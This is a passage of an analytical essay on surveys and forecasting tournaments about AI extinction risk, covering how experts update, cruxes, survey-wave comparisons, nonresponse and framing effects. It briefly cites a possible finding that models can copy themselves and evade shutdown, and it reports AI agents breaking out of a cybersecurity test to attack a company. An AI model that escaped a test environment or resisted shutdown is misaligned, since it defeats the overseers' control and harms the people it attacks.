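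### What the worried expected of others

Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. This is more direct evidence of false consensus about AI risk than any of the surveys of AI researchers provides.

This does not prove that worried participants gave their own views too much weight. When the true median is very low, people who are unsure of it tend to guess too high, whatever their own views. The worried participants had also spent part of the tournament among fellow experts, who were more worried than the superforecasters. To show that they overweighted their own views, an analyst would have to compare their errors with those of unworried participants who had seen the same discussions.

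Karger and colleagues say the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were ideal reasoners weighing weak evidence about the future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will come soon enough to prove them wrong. In support, they point out that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

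That pattern can also arise without bias, since someone who expects dangerous AI systems around 2050 should give a low probability of disaster by 2030 and a high one by 2100. The overestimates of other people's forecasts are better evidence of bias, because a sincere belief about 2050 doesn't explain a mistake about what colleagues think today.

### Accuracy so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each side had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

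| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by nearly 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios of the probabilities for all four results would favour them by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent. The results are far from independent, because general progress in AI would raise all four scores together.

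Across all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps the experts did better on AI and worse on hydrogen because specialists expect their own technology to advance quickly.

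Arguably, nobody was right to keep their forecasts unchanged on the short-run questions. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation, so most people would have done better by adopting the group's answer. Superforecasters in particular should have given more weight to the AI experts on how fast AI would improve.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risk, so accuracy on them gives no reason to side with either the worried or the unworried about extinction. The questions were also a poor test of whether someone can foresee upheaval. Simply predicting that nothing would change did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Correctly forecasting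 benchmark scores shows only that someone understood the speed of progress, and a person can expect very capable machines without expecting them to kill anyone.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### The adversarial collaboration

One explanation for the stalemate was that participants hadn't engaged properly with each other's arguments. For disagreements that a Delphi study can't settle, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute had already tried this and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Josh Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

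The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. The concerned group consisted of domain experts, and the sceptical group mainly of superforecasters. Karger estimates in the interview that each participant spent 50 to 100 hours thinking about the subject.

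| Group | Probability of catastrophe by 2100, before | After | Weight on the other side, in probability | Weight in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.0008 | 0.03 |

The weights treat each group as a single person who receives the other group's starting figure as advice. How the groups compare depends on the scale. Measured in probability, the concerned seem to have been 250 times as open to persuasion as the sceptics. Measured in odds, the changes were similar in size, since the sceptics raised their odds by a fifth and the concerned cut theirs by a quarter. In log-odds, both groups hardly moved. The gap between them shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% in log-odds.

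Even that may overstate the effect of the discussion. The organisers picked people because their views were far apart, and people who give an unusually extreme first answer tend to give a milder one the next time, whether or not they discuss the question in between.

### Looking for cruxes

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. They wanted questions that would resolve by 2030, so that events could settle part of the argument. For each candidate question, they estimated the probability that the event would happen and said what they would believe about AI risk if it did.

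The value of a crux depends on how much a person expects to change their forecast on learning the answer. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster called Eve puts the risk from AI at 3% and sees a 15% chance of a cyberattack that causes at least a hundred deaths or injuries before 2030. She would still say 3% after such an attack, so the question has no value to her as a crux.

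One of the best cruxes was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they would have to lower their estimate to about 0.09% if it didn't happen. Because they thought the finding so unlikely, they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

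A consistent forecaster can't expect her own estimate to rise or fall on average, since she should otherwise have changed it already, but she can expect the other side to move closer to her. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the crux and still expect it to bring them together by very different amounts. Suppose a hypothetical member of the concerned group starts at 25%, sees a 40% chance of the METR finding and would move to 35% if it came. She must then fall to about 18% if it doesn't, so that her expected estimate stays at 25%. A sceptic who thinks the finding almost certainly won't come expects the 24.9-point gap between them to shrink by about 6.5 points, mostly because her estimate will fall. She expects it to shrink by only about a third of a point, because on average she expects only his estimate to move.

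The best real crux would have closed about one percentage point of the 25-point gap, according to Karger. The concerned group said they would change their estimates considerably if two major powers were officially at war for at least a year before 2030, perhaps because war would speed up investment in AI. For the most part, though, neither side expected the next few years to resolve the disagreement.

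The groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that by 2100 AI systems would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the concerned 40%. Karger takes this to mean that much of the dispute is about timing. That may be right, but the thousand-year question also used a broader definition, which counted cases in which AI causes the population to fall by half or more and human wellbeing to drop sharply. A sceptic could expect such a disaster eventually and still think it very unlikely that AI will ever wipe everyone out.

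### Stubbornness, independence or worldview

The simplest explanation for the persistent disagreement is that people are stubborn. Karger and colleagues explain the tournament in a similar way, saying that people search for confirmation when nobody can prove them wrong. Karger doubts that lack of effort explains the result of the adversarial collaboration, since participants seemed to understand each other's arguments well by the end, and he sees no evidence that a thousand hours would have brought agreement. But people can understand an argument and still judge it unfairly. A stricter test of understanding would have each side write the other's case and ask its opponents whether they would accept it as their own. A test of fairness would have to hide which side an argument supports until participants had rated its quality.

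A more charitable reading is that participants were exercising independent judgement. By 2022 any superforecaster interested in AI risk knew that some experts were very worried, and probably allowed for this in their first answer, so hearing the same experts again would be no reason to change it. Independence also benefits the group, because a median is accurate only if the group's members make different mistakes, and people who copy each other make the same ones. This reading explains the later stages of the tournament better than it explains the initial gap. If both sides had already allowed for each other's opinions, they still disagreed by a factor of eight about how much weight those opinions deserved.

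In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior beliefs must assign the same probability to an event once each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. If two people still disagree under these conditions, either they started with different prior beliefs or at least one of them is reasoning badly.

Karger uses "a difference in worldview" to mean different priors. He found significant evidence that the two sides differ in their worldviews and in their long-run expectations. In the XPT, people who gave high probabilities to one kind of catastrophe tended to give high probabilities to others. This suggests that some people see civilisation as fragile and others expect it to cope, perhaps because they disagree about how well governments respond to danger. Fifty hours of discussion about AI would not necessarily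 change such a belief.

If worldview is the explanation, forecasters can learn from a discussion without converging. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% see the same piece of evidence, and both correctly judge it ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The sceptic should move to 1% and the expert to 77%. The gap between them triples in percentage points but stays the same in log-odds. An organiser who judged the discussion by convergence would call it a failure, even though both updated correctly.

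Organisers would have to ask about the evidence as well as the conclusion to tell these readings apart. For each main argument, participants could estimate how many times more likely the evidence would be in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. If the two sides gave similar ratios, their priors would explain the disagreement. If each side rated only the arguments that favoured it as strong evidence, confirmation-seeking would be the better explanation.

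The cruxes offer a partial version of this test. A sceptic who says that one finding from METR would raise his estimate tenfold considers himself open to persuasion. But people are often wrong about how they would react to bad news, and the sceptics were predicting their reaction to a finding they thought had a 1% chance of happening. If METR or a similar body reports that finding before 2030, the institute can ask the same sceptics for new estimates and check whether they have risen to 1%.

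## Change between survey waves

Forecasters on both sides of the extinction question hardly changed their estimates after months of argument. The ESPAI median, by contrast, rose from 5% in October 2023 to 10% in December 2024, but this could have happened without any researcher changing their mind.

Suppose a field has two camps, one that always answers 5% and one that always answers 10%. If the second camp makes up 45% of respondents in one wave and 55% in the next, the median jumps from 5% to 10%, while the mean rises only from 7.25% to 7.75%. The median depends only on the middle answer, so when most people answer in round numbers, a small change in who replies can move it from one round number to the next.

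### Splitting a change into parts

A mean and the share of people above a threshold both divide more neatly into parts than a median does. In this invented example, the surveyors count researchers who give extinction at least a 10% chance.

| | Share of first wave | Share of second wave | Gave at least 10%, first wave | Gave at least 10%, second wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer authors | 40% | 60% | 55% | 57% |
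| Established authors | 60% | 40% | 35% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 43% | 50.2% |

The total rises by 7.2 points. To find out where the rise came from, the analyst calculates

change = Σ (average size of group × change in its answer) + Σ (average answer of group × change in its size)

where each average is taken over the two waves. The first sum is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5, or 3.5 points, and comes from movement within the groups. The second is 0.2 × 56 − 0.2 × 37.5, or 3.7 points, and comes from the larger share of newer authors, who were more worried to begin with.

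Even the 3.5 points needn't come from changed minds, because the established authors who replied the second time may not be the ones who replied the first time. To measure changes within persons, the analyst has to know who answered twice. If each wave has the same number of respondents and a fraction *s* of them took part in both, then

change = *s* × (change among repeat respondents) + (1 − *s*) × (newcomers' answer − leavers' answer)

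Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in each wave took part in both, and their share rose by 3 points, while the 700 newcomers were 9 points above the 700 people they replaced. The total rise is again 7.2 points (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 9), but only 0.9 points come from observed changes in people's answers. The other 6.3 may have arisen because some newcomers changed their minds before their first survey, younger people entered the field with different views, or worried people became more willing to reply.

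ESPAI is a repeated cross-section: its organisers draw a new sample for each wave. This is a sensible way to find out what the field thinks in a given year, since a sample drawn in 2016 contains nobody who started publishing in 2020. But it can't show how much of a change between waves came from individuals changing their minds.

### Four waves of ESPAI

The organisers questioned researchers for the latest wave in December 2024 but published the paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026. These are the main results so far:

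| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | above 15% | about 17% | 15% | 10% |
| General extinction question, median | not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| General extinction question, mean | not asked | | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance that machines outperform humans at every task | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |
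| Even chance that all occupations are automatable | | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, and most of the earlier medians and response rates come from Grace. The 2024 organisers received 2,052 replies and removed 472 from people they had invited by mistake. If they didn't apply the same filter in 2023, that could explain some of the difference between the waves.

People often quote 5% for 2016 too, but that figure comes from a different question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists the median chances that respondents gave to five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%. The general question, about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, came later.

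The median doubled, but the mean rose by only 2.1 percentage points. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the general question in 2023 and that their answers had a standard deviation of 23 points. About half of all respondents get this version of the question, so roughly 745 people would have answered it in 2024. If their answers varied as much as those in 2023, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in the mean would run from about 0 to 4 points, and the rise would be barely distinguishable from chance.

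The share of worried respondents also suggests a modest change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2024 the share was 51% for the three extinction questions combined. The share therefore rose by at most 13 points, and perhaps hardly at all.

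The dates for human-level AI moved further. Portfolio points out that the time remaining until machines outperform humans at every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight of those 27 years simply passed, and the other 19 came from the earlier date. Most of that shift occurred between 2022 and 2023, when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that the date had moved by 13 years. (Portfolio's dates imply 12.)

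*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the 13-year shift toward earlier dates between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys as evidence that expert forecasts have changed. The collective forecast certainly has, and researchers had good reason to reconsider after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But AI Impacts also recruited from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, so part of the shift could come from adding researchers who already expected human-level AI sooner. An analyst could check by comparing the 2022 answers with those of the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two venues.

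If the new models did change researchers' minds about when human-level AI will arrive, their median probability of extinction still stayed at 5% in 2023. The two can be consistent because the general question about extinction risk has no deadline, so someone can expect the same danger sooner without thinking it more likely.

The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. They fit a curve to each person's estimates, average the curves and take the year in which the average reaches 50%, so the result isn't the median respondent's date. For full automation of labour, the median respondent in 2016 said 100 years, or 2116, while the combined figure from 2022 was 2164. Because these figures were calculated differently, it would be misleading to conclude from them that researchers had grown more cautious. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces a new analysis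 by Tom Adamczewski with open-source code, which lets anyone test how much such choices affect the dates.

### Who answered more than once

Some people probably took part in several waves. Grace presumes so, but gives no figures that link one person's answers across waves. The sample sizes limit how much the waves can overlap. Even if all 352 people from 2016 had replied again in 2024, they would make up only 22% of the 2024 sample. At least 73% of the 2023 respondents had not taken part in 2022.

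One outside study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, surveyed respondents from the 2016 wave again in late 2019. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, while researchers contacted for the first time gave 2060 for a similar milestone. The panel was small and its shift was not statistically significant. Still, anyone who compared the 2016 answers only with those of the new respondents would have concluded that opinion had barely changed, even though the people surveyed twice may have come to expect the milestone later.

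Repeat respondents also differ somewhat from their colleagues, because some of them had already read an argument for concern in an earlier wave of the survey. The 2016 questionnaire included an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous.

### The same researchers, asked differently

Question wording can shift the median answer within a single wave by as much as it changes between two waves. Alongside the general extinction question, AI Impacts asks some respondents for the probability that human inability to control future AI systems causes extinction or a similar loss of power. Grace lists medians of 5% for the general question and 10% for this narrower one in both 2022 and 2023. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be the more probable outcome. A computer assigned the versions at random, so differences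 of opinion between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. The narrower wording probably raised the median by bringing a vivid scenario to mind.

The effect on dates is much larger. Researchers in the 2024 wave estimated a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, and a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first.

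*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap between the occupation and task forecasts by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the question asks when occupations become automatable, not when employers will replace everyone, so this explanation doesn't fit. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Perhaps people asked about occupations think of the one hardest to automate, while people asked about tasks think of a very capable machine.

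Asking about the future in two ways produces two forecast dates, and the gap between them has narrowed from about 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Some researchers may have noticed that the two ideas are related, or the later date may have had more room to fall. Either way, a five-year change between waves is small compared with a 56-year gap between the two dates.

thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, describes the 2023 results as full of contradictions. AI Impacts accepts that answers depend on framing. It has kept all the framings in later waves and reports the differences, and Grace says the questions have stayed almost identical. This helps with measuring change, because a wording that always adds three points to people's answers adds them in both waves and drops out of the difference. It won't drop out if people come to read the words differently. After two years of using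 chatbots, a researcher may imagine something quite different by "future AI advances".

Karger and colleagues found a more extreme framing effect. They told some respondents the chances of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These respondents' estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Grace doubts that ESPAI's 5% stands for such a tiny number. She argues that someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5, and many respondents wrote 10 or 50. She also points out that people who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's. Her argument works well for the median but less well for answers of 0% and 1%, which, as she accepts, could stand for almost any probability below 1%.

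### Dietterich's objection and the people who didn't reply

In a Scientific American article about the 2023 wave, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, criticised the survey's questions. He thought many were written from the viewpoint of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Some asked respondents to assume that machines better than humans at every task will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to these questions could support alarming conclusions.

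That criticism is fair for the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, which assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists. A researcher who thinks such machines have a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of leading to disaster if they do, puts the overall risk at 5%, but newspapers could easily quote the 10%. The general extinction question doesn't make this assumption, and its median answer in 2023 was also 5%, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the headline figure.

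Grace answers the broader complaint about viewpoint by saying that half of the respondents rated everyday concerns, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Her invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress. She concedes that some respondents had outcomes other than literal extinction in mind, and that extinction itself may account for only a small fraction of the probability they gave.

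A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) worried that, with a response rate of 15%, researchers who don't worry about AI might have ignored the invitation, and that they would have answered differently. Grace has strong evidence that few people quit after starting the survey. In 2023 about 95% of those who answered one question reached the last page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. She has less evidence about those who never started. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but those who did reply gave higher medians for extinction risk, so having fewer of them lowers the result.

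Some people refuse because they dislike this kind of research. Based on a tiny informal poll, Grace thinks they might be 10% of non-respondents and would make little difference. She is right for 2023, when they would be 8.5% of everyone invited. Even if all of them would have answered below 5%, the corrected median would still be 5%. But in 2024 they would be 9% of those invited, and adding them on the same assumption would cut the share giving at least 10% from 51% to about 46%. The median would then fall below 10%, and the doubling would disappear.

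A constant bias affects the median in both waves, but only a change in bias affects the trend. The response rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024. Suppose 45% of the field were worried in both years, meaning they put the risk at 10% or more. If worried and unworried researchers replied equally often in 2023, but 11.3% of the worried and 8.9% of the unworried replied in 2024, the worried share of respondents would rise from 45% to 51% without anyone changing their mind. The organisers could easily miss such a small difference in response rates.

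### Half the field, or 3% of it

In 2025, Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a larger survey, with answers from more than 4,000 AI researchers. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk when an open question asked for their main concern. This result could be cited as evidence that AI researchers don't fear extinction, and it seems to contradict the ESPAI figures, but the two surveys asked respondents to do different things.

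| Survey | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2024 | Give a probability of extinction or similar loss of power | 51% gave at least 10% |
| ESPAI, 2024 | Rate how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years | 83% had substantial or extreme concern about false information, 43% about AI causing a catastrophe |
| University College London, 2025 | Name a main concern in their own words | 3% named existential risk |

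A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance and thinks deepfakes are already doing harm can give all three answers without contradicting herself. If everyone in the field agreed with her, one newspaper could report that all AI researchers see a serious risk of extinction, and another could report that none of them considers it a main concern.

The samples differ too. Grace criticises the London survey for its 4% response rate and its unclear method of choosing whom to invite, and says its organisers seem to have excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. She runs the rival survey, ESPAI, so she is not neutral, and its 10% response rate also leaves plenty of room for bias. But the difference in samples may matter less here than the difference in what respondents were asked to do. When ESPAI's respondents rated scenarios, they put false information far above catastrophe, which is roughly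 the ranking that an open question about main concerns would produce.

Differences between survey samples can be mistaken for changes in opinion. In a 2025 Pew survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), only 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of its long-term impact. The two surveys questioned different people, so the lower figure does not by itself show that experts lost confidence. Members of the public were also less favourable in the later survey, at 10% against Pew's 17%, so differences in the questions or recruitment may have lowered the results for both groups.

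Small surveys make false trends even easier to find. In the 2024 ESPAI wave, 34% of respondents preferred slower AI development. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and almost 40% wanted developers to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The gap is under 6 points, while the margin of error for a sample of 103 is about 9 points, and the two surveys also worded the question differently.

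The 2024 ESPAI respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2042, while the median LEAP expert in spring 2026 expected LEAP's panel to recognise AGI by 2050, if it ever does. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so its milestone should come before ESPAI's. LEAP's later date therefore probably reflects different people and a different question, including a possible delay before the panel agrees, rather than experts pushing back their forecasts.

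### What a panel adds

Because LEAP is a panel, an analyst can subtract each expert's earlier answer from their later one and see whether a small change in the median hides many large moves in opposite directions. With three answers, the analyst can also distinguish a lasting change from noise. An expert who goes from 5% to 10% and stays there has probably reconsidered, but one who then returns to 5% may have no firm opinion.

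Panelists' explanations also help. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had reached the threshold of dangerous capability, and expected governments to restrict such models soon. Others expected restrictions later, arguing that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action. Answers from before the announcement would show whether the news changed anyone's forecast or only gave people a new reason for the one they already had, which the explanations alone don't show.

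A difference between two LEAP medians shows updating only if the same people answered both times, though the institute titled its 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Suppose 180 of LEAP's 339 experts expect AGI by 2045 and the other 159 expect it later. If 30 of the first group drop out because they are too busy, only 150 of the remaining 309 expect it by 2045, and the median moves past that year. This could plausibly happen, because people with demanding jobs at AI companies may be the most likely both to drop out and to expect rapid progress. The remedy is to report changes only for people who answered both times, and to compare their first answers with those of the people who dropped out.

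A subtler problem is that taking part in a panel can itself change an expert's answers. An economist who has answered questions about AI every month for a year has read more about it than she otherwise would, and has probably become better at handling probabilities. Her change of mind may be genuine, but it doesn't show that economists in general have changed theirs, because those outside the panel haven't had the same experience. She may also repeat her last answer to seem consistent, or adjust her answers towards the institute's published results.

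Surveyors can measure the combined effect of practice and drop-out by putting the same questions to a fresh sample, recruited in the same way, in the same month. If repeat respondents say 2045 and new ones say 2050, the five-year difference is due to that effect, apart from chance. Surveyors could also measure change in individuals by inviting everyone from the last ESPAI wave again, and change in the field by adding new authors each time.

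### What researchers hear between waves

Researchers also learn about one another's views between waves, but not from a random sample. In May 2023 many leading figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that their warnings should be taken seriously, partly because many of them were independent of industry. For a researcher who thought that no respected colleague was worried, the list of names was evidence to the contrary. But researchers who disagreed with the statement had no way to record that by signing, so a long list is weak evidence of what share of the field agrees.

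The statement appeared between the 2022 and 2023 waves of ESPAI. If it had made many researchers more willing to admit worry, the median might have risen in October 2023, but it stayed at 5%. This is only weak evidence that the statement had little influence, because the median can miss a moderate shift and the 2023 wave added four venues.

Since the latest wave, an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July 2026. After Coxon resigned in September, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own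 contacts and admits that safety staff were over-represented. Viewers could easily overestimate how worried the typical employee is.

Earlier waves can also influence later ones, because Grace's invitations link to past results. She thinks few people would discover the extinction questions that way, since the linked pages don't feature them prominently, but anyone who reads far enough will see how colleagues answered last time.

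Chatbots may become another source of false consensus. Kauk asked 241 language models the general ESPAI question and got a median answer of 10%, with nine in ten models between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 2023, the middle 90% of researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. If researchers start asking a chatbot before they answer the survey, their answers could cluster around 10% and look like independent agreement.

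To find out whether such signals change experts' own beliefs or only their beliefs about what colleagues think, surveyors would have to ask about both in every wave. LEAP is well placed to do this because it runs monthly, but July 2026 was also the month when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. An expert whose estimate rose between June and August could have been reacting to the letter, to the attack, or to what colleagues said about either.
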